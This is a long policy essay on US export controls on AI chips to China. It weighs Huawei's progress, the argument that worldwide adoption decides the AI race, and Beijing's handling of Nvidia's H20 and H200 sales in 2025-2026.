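The Soviet Union offers a test of whether a protected market is enough. From about 1950, the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. Soviet computer makers had a guaranteed home market and a government that badly wanted their products. In the late 1960s, planners chose to copy IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, and the first copies appeared in the early 1970s. Copying let them use IBM's software, but they started years late and had to keep copying. By the 1980s, Soviet computing was roughly a decade behind.

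China is in a much better position than the Soviet Union was. Soviet factories had little reason to please their customers, whereas Huawei has to compete with Cambricon, Alibaba and others. Chinese companies also sell electronics all over the world, and many of their engineers have worked abroad. In addition, CoCom controlled far more of what the Soviet Union needed. The Soviet case shows that a captive market can leave an industry well behind, but China will probably not stay as far behind as the Soviet Union did.

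Critics of export controls often cite the satellite case. Congress moved commercial communications satellites onto the munitions list in 1998, after American companies had helped China investigate failed rocket launches. Buyers then needed State Department licenses even for small American parts. European manufacturers began advertising satellites with no American parts, and some of these went up on Chinese rockets. The American share of satellite manufacturing fell from around 60% in the late 1990s to around 40% within a decade, by the industry's own count, although other factors also contributed. Congress eased the restrictions in 2012.

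The main winners in that case were allied companies that already made good satellites. No European company sells a substitute for Nvidia's best chips, so the comparison doesn't fit chips very well. It fits chipmaking equipment much better, because ASML and Tokyo Electron can sell China machines that American companies can't. That supports the MATCH Act's aim of getting allies to adopt matching controls. The satellite case also suggests a risk that companies that resent American rules will try to design out American parts. ASML would find this difficult because its Cymer subsidiary, which makes its light sources, is in San Diego.

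### Does the delay outweigh the motivation?

Huawei's history suggests how far the loss of foreign suppliers has set it back. In 2019, it launched the Ascend 910, a chip made by TSMC that could perform 256 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Nvidia's best data center chip at the time could perform 125 trillion, and the A100 reached 312 trillion the next year. In rated speed, Huawei was about level with Nvidia. In 2020, the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC. Huawei is now around four years behind, and it is hard to see how better access to customers could have made up for that.

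The motivation has also had visible effects. Chinese chipmakers have more revenue and more users, and Huawei has worked hard on stacking and large systems. Software may benefit most. Epoch AI describes a possible cycle in which Chinese developers, short of Nvidia chips, run more work on Ascend, find its faults and help Huawei fix them. It thinks the cycle is at an early stage.

For the rest of this decade, the delay looks larger. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, China's memory makers expand HBM production 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, and Huawei produces the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That would be about 14 to 20 times Huawei's 2026 output but still less than Nvidia's in 2026. Such a delay serves the broad aim of keeping a lead in AI better than it serves the narrow military one.

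From about 2028, Huawei's chip output could be limited by demand instead of by a shortage of memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese memory makers can supply to Huawei, and that this falls to 11 times in 2028. Once Huawei has enough memory, any customers it gains because of the chip controls could lead it to make more chips. The case for relaxing those controls to deprive Huawei of customers is therefore weak now but may become stronger. Equipment controls would still keep each Huawei chip slow, unless the company can compensate by stacking. Huawei hopes that stacking will let it match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometer process in 2031 without an EUV machine. If Congress passes the MATCH Act this month, the act's rules will lapse around the end of that same year.

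## Why might worldwide adoption decide the AI race?

Most of the world's people live outside the United States and China, and Nvidia and Huawei both hope to supply them. According to the adoption argument, the country whose AI technology these people use most widely will win the AI race.

### Brad Smith's testimony

On May 8, 2025, five days before the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, Brad Smith of Microsoft told the Senate Commerce Committee that the "number one factor" in whether America or China wins is whose technology the rest of the world adopts most broadly (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). He pointed out that 18% of the world's people live in China and 4% in the United States, which leaves 78% elsewhere. He expected network effects to decide the contest, meaning that a product becomes more useful to each customer as more people use it. He said the lesson of Huawei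 and 5G was that whoever gets there first is hard to replace.

Smith was more cautious in his written testimony, *Winning the AI race*. He described three contests: inventing the technology, getting Americans to use it, and exporting it. He wrote only that the fastest first mover would "likely" win the export contest.

Axios reported Smith's conclusion as "We need to export with the right rules", while the transcript has "the right kinds of controls". He wanted to keep the AI Diffusion Rule's security standards and drop its caps on how many chips a country could buy. Even the most advanced chips could then go abroad if a trusted company ran the data center. The company would have to secure the building and its network, prevent anyone from diverting the chips, keep the Chinese military out, and block uses such as designing a biological weapon.

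He also wanted the United States to assure buyers of "sustained and uninterrupted access". He told the senators that the caps had signaled to 120 countries that they couldn't necessarily count on American supply. A government planning to run its hospitals or tax system on AI would be reluctant to depend on a supplier that might stop selling.

Microsoft had a lot of money at stake. It was building AI infrastructure in more than 40 countries, and it would be an obvious candidate for the role of trusted company.

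### Selling to allies and selling to China

Lisa Su, who runs AMD, made a similar case at the same hearing in *Winning the AI Race* (Su, 2025). She said that partners who can't get American platforms will adopt alternatives that are less advanced today but "will mature over time". She also described a cycle in which more customers attract more developers, who improve the technology, which attracts more customers. AMD had money at stake too. Tom's Hardware's *After projecting losses of $1.5 billion* reports that AMD had just taken an $800 million charge because of export controls.

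The Trump administration adopted the argument that summer. Its plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), calls for exporting the full AI stack to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. It describes failing to meet foreign demand as "an unforced error" because those countries would turn to America's rivals. It also calls for denying adversaries advanced compute and exploring ways to verify where chips are.

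Smith, Su and the Action Plan focused mainly on allies and other friendly countries. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, also said in July 2025 that he didn't want advanced chips going to adversaries, according to MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions*. But later, on The Hugh Hewitt Show, he defended selling the H200 to China. He called it a "lagging" chip and said selling it would take revenue and developers away from Huawei.

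Jensen Huang of Nvidia wants "all the AI developers in the world", including those in China, to build on American technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang nearly lost his composure when pressed*. He fears a split in which open-source models run only on foreign chips while closed models run on American ones. Nvidia would sell more chips if Washington agreed with him.

One can easily accept Smith's argument and reject Huang's. A chip sold to a Polish company gives China no compute unless someone diverts it or rents it out, whereas selling one to Alibaba gives a Chinese competitor compute immediately. The seller has to hope that Alibaba's dependence on American technology is worth more than that compute. Smith's safeguards are meant to keep chips away from some of the buyers that Huang wants to supply.

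Smith's version rests on five premises:

1. A country gains from a technology like AI by using it widely.
2. The first supplier in a foreign market is hard to displace.
3. Customers who adopt one layer of the American stack tend to adopt the others.
4. If the United States withholds its technology, buyers will turn to a rival's.
5. Safeguards can keep exported chips out of the wrong hands.

### 1. Does a country gain by using AI widely?

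Economists call electricity and computing general-purpose technologies because they change how almost every industry works. Smith told the Senate that the countries that gained most from such technologies were the fastest to adopt them, and not always the ones that invented them. His account closely resembles the theory in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University.

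Ding argues that a country rises by spreading new technology across its economy rather than by dominating the newest industries. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in synthetic dyes, which were high technology at the time, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding credits American manufacturers with spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, Japan took over much of the market for memory chips and consumer electronics. The United States stayed ahead, in his account, because it used computers across more of its economy and trained more people to program them.

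Widespread adoption of a new technology can take decades. Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882. The economic historian Paul David, in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), found that electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and took about two more decades to reach half. Owners had to redesign their factories to get much benefit from electricity. Companies may similarly have to reorganize their work around AI.

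Ding's cases are suggestive, but there are only a few, and other factors could have contributed to the outcomes. The United States also had more people and natural resources than Germany, and Japan had a financial crisis in the 1990s. Still, it is hard to see how a country could get rich from AI it hardly used.

Ding's theory is mainly about adoption at home, which is a problem for Smith's argument. American output is roughly $30 trillion a year, so a 1% increase from wider use of AI at home would be worth $300 billion a year. To gain as much from exports, American companies would need an extra $300 billion in annual profit, which would take far more than $300 billion in sales.

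Exports can even help competitors catch up, since most of the benefit goes to the other country when American AI makes its factories more productive. Britain feared this and restricted exports of textile machinery until 1843, although smugglers and emigrating mechanics still got much of it out. The fear makes less sense if the customer is an ally, whose prosperity the United States should welcome.

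Smith links exports to strength at home through what he calls a flywheel. Customers pay for applications, and that revenue funds more data centers and better models, which attract more customers. This is plausible because developing a model costs the same however many people use it. A model that costs $1 billion to develop costs $10 per user with 100 million users, but $2.50 with 400 million. So foreign customers can help pay for the AI that Americans use. That is a good reason to want exports, but not nearly enough to make them the number one factor.

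### 2. Is the first supplier hard to displace?

Smith's evidence is the history of telecommunications equipment. Lucent, Alcatel, Ericsson and Nokia built the early products and defined the international standards. Huawei then invested heavily, the Chinese government subsidized its sales, and its equipment became the backbone of many countries' networks, especially in the developing world.

Huawei is an odd example of first-mover advantage, because it came after its Western competitors and still won customers from them. Its history is better evidence that a subsidized rival with good products can win over an established supplier's customers. If the same happens in AI, exporting early won't be enough to keep customers.

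Huawei's equipment was hard to replace once operators had installed it. Most early 5G networks relied on the operator's existing 4G network to set up connections, and the two worked together best if they came from the same supplier. An operator with Huawei's 4G equipment therefore had a reason to buy Huawei's 5G. When Britain ordered its operators in 2020 to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, the government expected this to cost up to £2 billion and delay the 5G rollout by two to three years. American regulators estimated that replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment, mostly in small rural networks, would cost about $5 billion.

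AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) argues that AI differs from 5G because AI chips are general-purpose, and their owner can run almost any model on them. A country that buys Huawei's 5G hardware has to use Huawei's 5G software too.

AI chips also go out of date within a few years, so an operator that wants to stay competitive will have to buy again, and Huawei can bid for the order. The first supplier still has some advantages, because the operator has trained its engineers on that supplier's systems and built the power and cooling to suit them. But switching brands when buying a data center's next chips is much easier than replacing the equipment on thousands of radio towers.

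Network effects are also much weaker for some AI products than for others. A programmer benefits when others use the same chips, because they find bugs and write software that the programmer can reuse. A lawyer who asks a model to summarize a contract gets little direct benefit from other people using the same model, but may benefit indirectly, since developers learn from what their customers do. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told the senators that this feedback is hard for a competitor to match, though he admitted he was "talking my book", meaning that the argument served his own business interests.

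### 3. Does one layer bring the others with it?

Nvidia's CUDA software is the best example of lock-in, where the difficulty and expense of switching keep customers on a technology after a better or cheaper one appears. McMahon's *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* describes how CUDA caught on. When Nvidia released it in 2007, few scientists used graphics chips for general computing. Programmers wanted chips to run their software on, and buyers wanted software for their chips, so neither had much reason to go first. Nvidia made CUDA work on the gaming cards that millions of people already owned, gave the software away, and sent engineers to help researchers adapt their programs. By 2012, researchers were using CUDA to train AlexNet, the image-recognition model that helped start the modern AI boom.

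Programmers have since written a huge amount of code for CUDA, which runs only on Nvidia's chips. A programmer who switches to another company's chips may have to rewrite much of that code, do without Nvidia's highly tuned libraries and solve problems that few others have had.

A buyer will normally rewrite its code for a rival's chips if the savings are large enough. Suppose that switching takes ten engineers two years, at $300,000 each a year, or $6 million in all. If the rival's chips are 30% cheaper and equally good, a company buying $10 million worth saves only $3 million and should stay with Nvidia, while one buying $100 million worth saves $30 million and should switch. Because rewriting the code costs about the same in both cases, CUDA does less to keep the largest buyers with Nvidia, and they matter most in a contest over whole countries.

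Huawei is trying to make it easier for developers to switch from Nvidia's chips to its own. Most AI programmers use PyTorch, a free set of tools that passes their work to Nvidia's CUDA software, instead of writing CUDA code themselves. Huawei has written an adapter that passes this work to its own chips. It also supports ONNX, a common file format that lets a developer train a model on Nvidia's chips and run it on other hardware. McMahon considers running trained models Huawei's most immediate opening, but she quotes a developer who called working with one of Huawei's chips "a road full of pitfalls". She suggests that AI could help by translating and tuning code, which would weaken Nvidia's hold on customers everywhere.

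All of this ties customers to a chip, but not to American models. AI Frontiers reports that Chinese developers trained 100 of 103 models on American hardware, so in their case using American chips didn't lead to using American models. In his testimony, Smith also listed DeepSeek among the suppliers of the stack's model layer, and told the senators that Microsoft had modified DeepSeek's open-source model to remove harmful behavior. Microsoft did ban its employees from using DeepSeek's app.

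Customers can also switch models fairly cheaply. DeepSeek and many others accept requests in the same format as OpenAI, so a programmer can sometimes switch by changing a web address, an access key and the name of the model. A company still has to test the new model on its own work. If it spends $1 million a year on a model, a rival costs 30% less and the testing costs $100,000, the switch pays for itself in four months. Switching is harder for a company that has connected a model to its email, files and internal software, because it has to redo those connections too.

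At the hearing, Senator Andy Kim asked Altman whether countries that build on American infrastructure would then use American applications. Altman wants the whole world on the American stack, but he said only that building on American infrastructure probably made this "marginally more likely".

Dean Ball, the main staff author of the White House order on exporting the AI stack, warned in a quote published by AI Frontiers that America could subsidize data centers abroad and find them "being used to run models from China or elsewhere". He proposes that American model developers help build the data centers and run services in them. This would work better than selling chips alone, because the customer would be buying a working service. But the customer could still run another model alongside it unless the contract prohibited that.

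Huang worries about the reverse, that popular models could draw customers to a particular chip. In *dwarkesh jensen case for chips china transcript* (2026), a clip from an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Huang says it would be a "horrible outcome" for America if DeepSeek's models came out on Huawei's chips first. When Patel asks why such a model wouldn't still run on any chip, as it does now, Huang answers that DeepSeek might optimize it for Huawei's design.

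A popular model could lead its users to buy the chips it was designed for, because developers choose number formats and arrange calculations to suit particular hardware. In August 2025, DeepSeek said it had adopted a number format designed for upcoming Chinese chips. But other engineers can convert an open-weight model to run on different chips, and Nvidia has a strong incentive to make popular models run well on its own products. Conversion would probably take some work and sacrifice some speed. If Huang is right that the spread of models increases demand for the chips they suit, the United States could also respond by publishing better open-weight models of its own. The Action Plan recommends encouraging such models, partly because they could become global standards.

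### 4. Will buyers turn to a rival?

Sacks claimed in 2025 that China was already exporting Huawei chips and DeepSeek models to developing countries. He wrote that the United States would lose the race in large parts of the world unless American technology was just as easy to get. Michael Intrator, who runs the American cloud company CoreWeave, told the Senate that countries would accept a worse system rather than go without one.

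Huawei wasn't yet exporting AI chips in December 2025 because it couldn't meet demand in China, according to AI Frontiers. If it sent a tenth of its 2026 output abroad, it would have about 88,000 H100-equivalents to sell, based on Epoch AI's estimate. Two countries could buy all of them without reaching the AI Diffusion Rule's ordinary caps, which were about 50,000 H100s per country. Huawei therefore can't replace Nvidia in India or Saudi Arabia any time soon.

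The same 88,000 could still supply many small countries, giving 88 governments the equivalent of 1,000 H100s each. With 1,000 H100s, a government could serve about 11 million people if each used 10,000 tokens a day on an efficient model like DeepSeek's V3. Beijing might decide that supplying such projects was worth a slightly worse shortage at home, since they could help it build relationships before Huawei had many chips to sell. So Smith's concern is reasonable for small countries now, and it may become reasonable for larger ones if Huawei gets enough memory later in the decade.

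Models are easier to replace than chips. A customer who loses access to an American model can download a Chinese one the same day and run it on American chips. This makes withholding models riskier for American market share than withholding chips, as long as the Chinese model is good enough for the job.

A country that can get plenty of Nvidia chips today may still want a second supplier if it thinks Washington could cut it off. Smith's promise of lasting access is meant to keep such countries from looking for one. But the promise conflicts with another reason for wanting adoption, which is influence. Altman spoke of the leverage America gets from worldwide use of iPhones and Google. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), describe how governments use central positions in global networks to cut off adversaries or spy on them. A state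 can threaten to cut off a customer only if it keeps the power to do so, and a customer that knows this will look for alternatives.

The United States could reserve cutoffs for extreme cases, such as war, and most customers would probably accept that risk. The order that took Anthropic's newest models offline in June 2026 made such restraint harder to believe, because it affected everyone, including allies and ordinary businesses. If the United States firmly promised access, adoption would still bring in money, but it would give Washington less power over customers than some officials hope for.

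### 5. Can safeguards keep chips out of the wrong hands?

The scale of chip smuggling into China shows that ordinary export safeguards let chips through. AI Frontiers argues that American companies have no control over chips after selling them.

Smith's proposal was stricter than an ordinary sale because a trusted company would keep running the data center after the chips arrived. That company could count the chips, check who its customers are and refuse service. The largest alleged smuggling cases involved servers that passed through intermediaries in Southeast Asia, so they are weak evidence of how often chips would disappear from a data center that Microsoft runs itself. Microsoft would lose far more from a scandal than it could gain by letting a few thousand chips go missing.

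Even so, a small rate of leakage could send many chips to China. If American companies exported the equivalent of 5 million H100s a year and 2% ended up in China, Chinese users would gain the equivalent of 100,000, about a ninth of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Officials would have to weigh that against the benefits of exporting the other 98%.

Keeping out the wrong users is harder than tracking the chips, because a customer may hide behind a shell company or encrypt its data. A large training run is easy to notice because it uses thousands of chips for weeks, but someone using a few chips to get a model's help with a weapon is much harder to spot. A customer that also has the model's weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

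AI Frontiers favors renting foreign customers time on chips in the United States or close allies, where operators would be easier to supervise. American companies would earn money for as long as the customer stayed, and they could offer models without handing over the weights. But many governments want AI infrastructure on their own soil so that they don't depend on someone else's. They might prefer a local data center from Huawei, even if its chips were worse.

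Smith's approach is a sensible compromise for countries where a trusted operator is available. It resembles the AI Diffusion Rule's route for approved companies, but without the national caps. However, it gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, which a country that wants its own AI industry may not see as friendly. It also would do little for Huang, since no American company would be running Alibaba's data centers in China.

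### Does a lead in capability matter more?

The main rival view is that the United States should care more about having the best AI than about selling it to the most people. Feith thinks compute is likely to decide the competition, because developers with more of it can train larger models and run more experiments. He also wants American technology to dominate world markets, but he argues that selling as many chips as possible to China could undermine that goal by helping Chinese companies train better models, build stronger cloud services and export both. If he is right, American AI companies could lose market share in countries such as Brazil even if Nvidia gained it in China.

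The case for putting capability first is strongest if AI speeds up AI research. Dario Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that the United States might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI systems will help build smarter AI systems. Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers.

Suppose an American developer is eight months ahead of a Chinese one, and that AI doubles the speed of research once it reaches a certain level. The American developer reaches that level first, and in the eight months before its competitor does, it makes what would once have been 16 months of progress. The competitor then speeds up too, so it may still be eight months behind by the calendar, but the gap in ability has doubled. If AI made research five times as fast, the gap would be 40 months of ordinary progress. A government could use that lead, for example,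 to find and fix weaknesses in its own networks while exploiting those in an opponent's.

In that situation, it would hardly matter if more Indonesian companies used Chinese chatbots. Market share takes years to build, and by then the leading country could have used its advantage.

The speedup may be smaller than this. Researchers still have to test their ideas, which takes chips and time. Published papers and distillation would also help the Chinese developer keep up. And a government gets no benefit from a highly capable model until people use it, so an army that is slow to adopt it could waste most of an eight-month lead. In this respect, Ding's theory applies to military power as well as economic growth.

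The two views also overlap. Customers' money helps pay for the chips that train the next model, so American developers might struggle to stay ahead if they lost their foreign markets. Altman suggested training models in the United States and running them in data centers built with partners abroad. That would give foreign customers American AI while keeping the most sensitive work at home.

The views conflict when chips are scarce. AI Frontiers notes that American AI companies have faced shortages and compete with foreign buyers for the same supply. An H200 sent to an American cloud company's site in Poland can at least run an American model. One sold to a Chinese developer is unavailable to American companies and can help the developer catch up. Someone who expects AI to greatly speed up research within a few years would consider that sale a bad trade, even if it kept the buyer on CUDA for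 a decade.

### What would count as winning?

The people who want America to win the race don't agree on what winning is.

| Who | What winning means | Chips for China |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | The rest of the world uses American technology more than Chinese | Prevent diversion |
| Su | Other countries build on American platforms | Some restrictions |
| Sacks | American companies have about 80% of the market in five years | Older chips only |
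| Huang | All AI developers build on American technology | Sell |
| Action Plan | America has the largest AI ecosystem and sets global standards | Deny advanced compute |
| Feith | America keeps its lead in compute and sells its full stack worldwide | Deny advanced compute |

Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, as saying that "the metric is market share", but notes that market share is difficult to calculate. Sacks has described the goal in at least two ways. Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation* reports that he hopes for 80% of the AI market, while MeriTalk quotes a goal of 80% of global compute. The second goal is much easier to reach. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 put Nvidia's share of the computing power produced by Nvidia and Huawei at 96%. Measured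 by chips, America is already winning by a wide margin, and selling chips to DeepSeek could increase its share further.

Revenue is misleading in a different way, because a company that downloads a Chinese open-weight model pays its developer nothing. The model could become very popular without showing up in sales figures. Measuring how much people use each model would account for this, but outsiders can't see what companies run on their own computers.

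Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council warned that, unless Americans know where the race is going, "it will be hard to say when we've won". A hospital that runs a Chinese model on Nvidia chips uses American AI by Sacks's compute measure, but Chinese AI if adoption is measured by counting models.

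## Did offering Nvidia chips to China keep it dependent on them?

China mostly turned the offer down. The Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in the summer of 2025 and the much faster H200 from early 2026, but the Chinese government kept most of these chips out. Chinese companies still wanted them. By October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking about three times as much for an H200 server as a year earlier. So the episode is better evidence of what Beijing will allow than of whether Chinese developers could manage without Nvidia.

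### The H20

Nvidia sold about $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, roughly 12% of its data center revenue. That month, the US government told the company it needed a license to send the chip to China. As a result, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and canceled supplies, according to its quarterly report for May to July 2026 (Nvidia, 2026).

The administration changed its mind in July 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the aim was to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, while withholding the best ones. He called the H20 Nvidia's "fourth best" chip. In August, President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of the revenue from these sales. Fortune (2025) reports that the government had still not published a rule for collecting the money when Nvidia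 announced its results at the end of that month. Nvidia thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the next quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved.

Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips. The country's internet regulator had already summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors, and officials began asking Chinese companies why they needed the H20 when they could buy domestic chips. According to the Financial Times, some officials had found Lutnick's remarks insulting. In September, the regulator reportedly also told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China.

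China approved Nvidia's 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, on condition that Nvidia treat Chinese customers fairly. On September 15, China's antitrust authority announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken this condition by offering them degraded products, which American law required it to do. Another Chinese agency had already objected that Nvidia's chips might be unsafe to buy.

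Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s that quarter, according to a summary of its November 2025 earnings call by the software company VectorShift. That was about 1% of its H20 sales in the quarter before the license requirement. The government's 15% share would have been $7.5 million.

### The H200

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The January 2026 rule and tariff put this into effect. Chinese companies could roughly match the H20, the chip previously on offer, but the H200 does arithmetic nearly seven times as fast.

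Beijing first responded by stopping Nvidia's H200 at the border. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) describes reports that Chinese customs authorities had told shipping agents the chip wasn't permitted, and that officials had told technology companies not to buy it "unless necessary". China published no ban. CNAS compares this to the fertilizer controls of 2021, when China used customs inspections to slow exports and could adjust the flow from week to week without changing a law.

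The US government began granting licenses in February, and by May it had approved 10 Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But Nvidia had made few deliveries, and in mid-July Li (2026) still described them as negligible in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*.

That month, Beijing started letting some chips in, with conditions. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026) summarizes a report by The Information that officials told companies they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, but should prefer Chinese chips for running them. The total might be less than 200,000. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the United States was thought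 to have licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, and that most had to stay outside the mainland.

Most of those chips went no further than Hong Kong. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, but it has its own customs border with the mainland, so an H200 that Nvidia delivers there counts as delivered to China under US law even though mainland China hasn't imported it. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, two people told Reuters. Running them all there would take nearly 0.8 gigawatts, and the city can't supply that much, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

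On November 17, Colette Kress, who ran Nvidia for about two weeks between Jensen Huang's resignation and his return, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter to October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress gave no reason. Beijing's restrictions are an obvious possible reason, but Nvidia also had little to gain by continuing. Kress had told investors in Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that these sales lowered its profit margins. Nvidia was paying the 25% tariff itself because it couldn't pass the cost on to Chinese buyers, and it already had more orders for newer chips than it could fill.

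### How many chips was that?

The reported numbers fall a long way between the orders and the mainland.

| What the figure counts | H200s | Reported by |
|---|---:|---|
| Chinese orders by January 2026 | More than 2,000,000 | IFP |
| The most the US rule would allow | 850,000 | CNAS |
| Waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | 600,000 | AsiaOne |
| The most Beijing might approve, July 2026 | Under 200,000 | AsiaOne |
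| Nvidia's licensed sales, late April to late October 2026, at $30,000 a chip | Under 110,000 | Calculated from Nvidia and AsiaOne |
| Received by each of several large internet companies | 10,000 | AsiaOne |

The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Licensed H200s brought in less than 1% of the company's $89 billion data center revenue in the quarter to July and $2.4 billion in the next, a total of less than $3.3 billion. At that total, 600,000 chips would have sold for less than $5,500 each, far too low a price for an H200. Some of the stockpile could be unsold stock, which wouldn't count as revenue yet, or chips that middlemen had bought elsewhere, or the two people could be wrong. The sales figures are the better guide to what Chinese customers bought under license because they come from company accounts.

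### Where the 890,000 comes from

The think tank CNAS published its estimate three days after the January rule. The rule limits Chinese purchases of each chip to half of what American customers have received, so CNAS needed to know how many H200s Americans had bought, a figure Nvidia doesn't publish.

CNAS started from Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hopper-generation chips, including H100s and H200s, by the end of 2025. Because the H200 only came out in the second quarter of 2024, CNAS estimated that about 2 million of these chips were H200s. It then added total sales of AMD's MI325X, which equaled 97,000 H200s in computing power.

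To find the American share, CNAS used another Epoch AI estimate, that the United States had 74.4% of the world's AI compute in early 2025 and all other countries except China had 11.5%. That gives the United States about 85% of the compute outside China. Half of the American chips could then go to China:

(2,000,000 + 97,000) × 0.85 × 0.5 ≈ 890,000 H200-equivalents.

The 2 million figure is the weakest because it depends on a guess about how Hopper sales divided between two products. The limit would fall to about 680,000 if the true figure was 1.5 million and rise to 1.1 million if it was 2.5 million. CNAS also assumed that H200s were distributed around the world in the same way as AI compute generally. It expected the limit to change little because American buyers had moved on to newer chips. CNAS estimates that the total would reach 2.3 million H200-equivalents if the government also licensed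 every other chip the rule newly allows, such as the H100.

CNAS said its figure for the limit, 890,000 H200s, was more than twice what Chinese factories would make in 2026. It put their output at the equivalent of 390,000 H200s, the average of two forecasts. That now looks too low, since Epoch AI expects Huawei alone to make the equivalent of 880,000 H100s, which do arithmetic at the same speed as H200s. By that forecast, the limit would equal about one year of Huawei's production.

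Nvidia's licensed sales were at most about an eighth of the CNAS estimate. CNAS was estimating what the rule would permit, so the low sales don't make it wrong, and it discussed Beijing's reluctance in the same article. But the Chinese government seems to have kept sales down, not any safeguard in the American rule. If Beijing relented and Washington kept approving licenses, most of the allowance would still be available.

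Even the small deliveries were useful. A company with 10,000 H200s running at 40% of full speed could repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3 in about 10 days. A training run of 10^26 operations would take most of a year.

### Chips and rare earths

China's ability to hurt American manufacturers gave the administration another reason to allow the sales. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets inside car motors, missiles and hard drives. On April 4, 2025, it answered new American tariffs by requiring export licenses for seven of these metals and for magnets that contain them. Within weeks, carmakers were short of parts, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week in May.

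The two governments reached a truce in London in June. China agreed to approve more magnet exports, and the United States lifted some recent restrictions, including one on chip design software. After the H20 decision in July, Lutnick said it had been part of the agreement on magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 a "negotiating chip".

In October, China went further and copied the foreign direct product rule. Foreign companies would need Beijing's permission to export goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the goods' value, with special scrutiny for goods used to make advanced chips. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. When he met Xi Jinping on October 30, China suspended the new rules for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended the Entity List to companies owned by listed organizations. Less than six weeks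 later, Trump allowed sales of the H200 to China. He said he had told Xi and that Xi had responded positively.

It isn't clear that the H200 was part of a deal. If it was, the United States gave Beijing something it didn't much want. The Financial Times had reported in August that Chinese officials wanted looser controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the part that most limits Huawei's output. That suggests China meant to replace Nvidia's chips rather than keep relying on them.

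CNAS thought in January that Beijing was staying vague about its position on the H200 partly to keep leverage before Trump and Xi met again in the spring. If so, the customs block was a bargaining move as well as an industrial policy, and the number of chips that customs let in is a poor measure of how many China needed.

Using chip rules this way also weakens the idea that China's dependence on Nvidia gives America power. The United States could threaten to cut off Chinese companies that relied on Nvidia, but it had just learned that China could threaten to close American car factories in return.

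### The case for selling

Huang said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He has estimated that market at about $50 billion a year. The argument for selling there is that the sales would pay for American research, keep Chinese programmers writing for CUDA and take customers from Huawei.

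The argument that Nvidia needs Chinese sales to fund its research is weak at the moment. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia spent $7.1 billion on research and development and returned $26 billion to its shareholders, so it wasn't short of money for engineers. It also expects shortages of parts to limit its sales until at least January 2028, so a sale to China partly replaces a sale to another customer. This would change if the AI boom slowed and Nvidia had chips to spare.

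Nvidia's CUDA software is a better reason to think that selling the chips keeps China dependent on them. CNAS opposes the sales, but grants in *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025) that the software makes customers more likely to keep buying from Nvidia. Nvidia argues that losing China has helped its competitors gain more developers and customers, who will help them compete in other countries. Nvidia has an interest in saying this, but programmers who work on Huawei's chips do make them easier for others to use.

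Beijing's behavior supports the argument. Chinese officials kept H200s out while Chinese companies were short of compute, and they would have had little industrial reason to do so if buying the chips did nothing to slow Huawei down. They presumably thought that Huawei would lose customers if Chinese companies could buy unlimited Nvidia chips. But a government that believes this and can order customs to stop shipments won't let the strategy work.

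### The case against

CNAS compares chips to generators. A utility keeps control over its customers because it can raise the price or turn off the power, while a generator maker loses control once it sells the machine. Similarly, a Chinese company could buy Nvidia chips for as long as it needed them, write its own software to run on them, and switch to Huawei when Huawei was ready.

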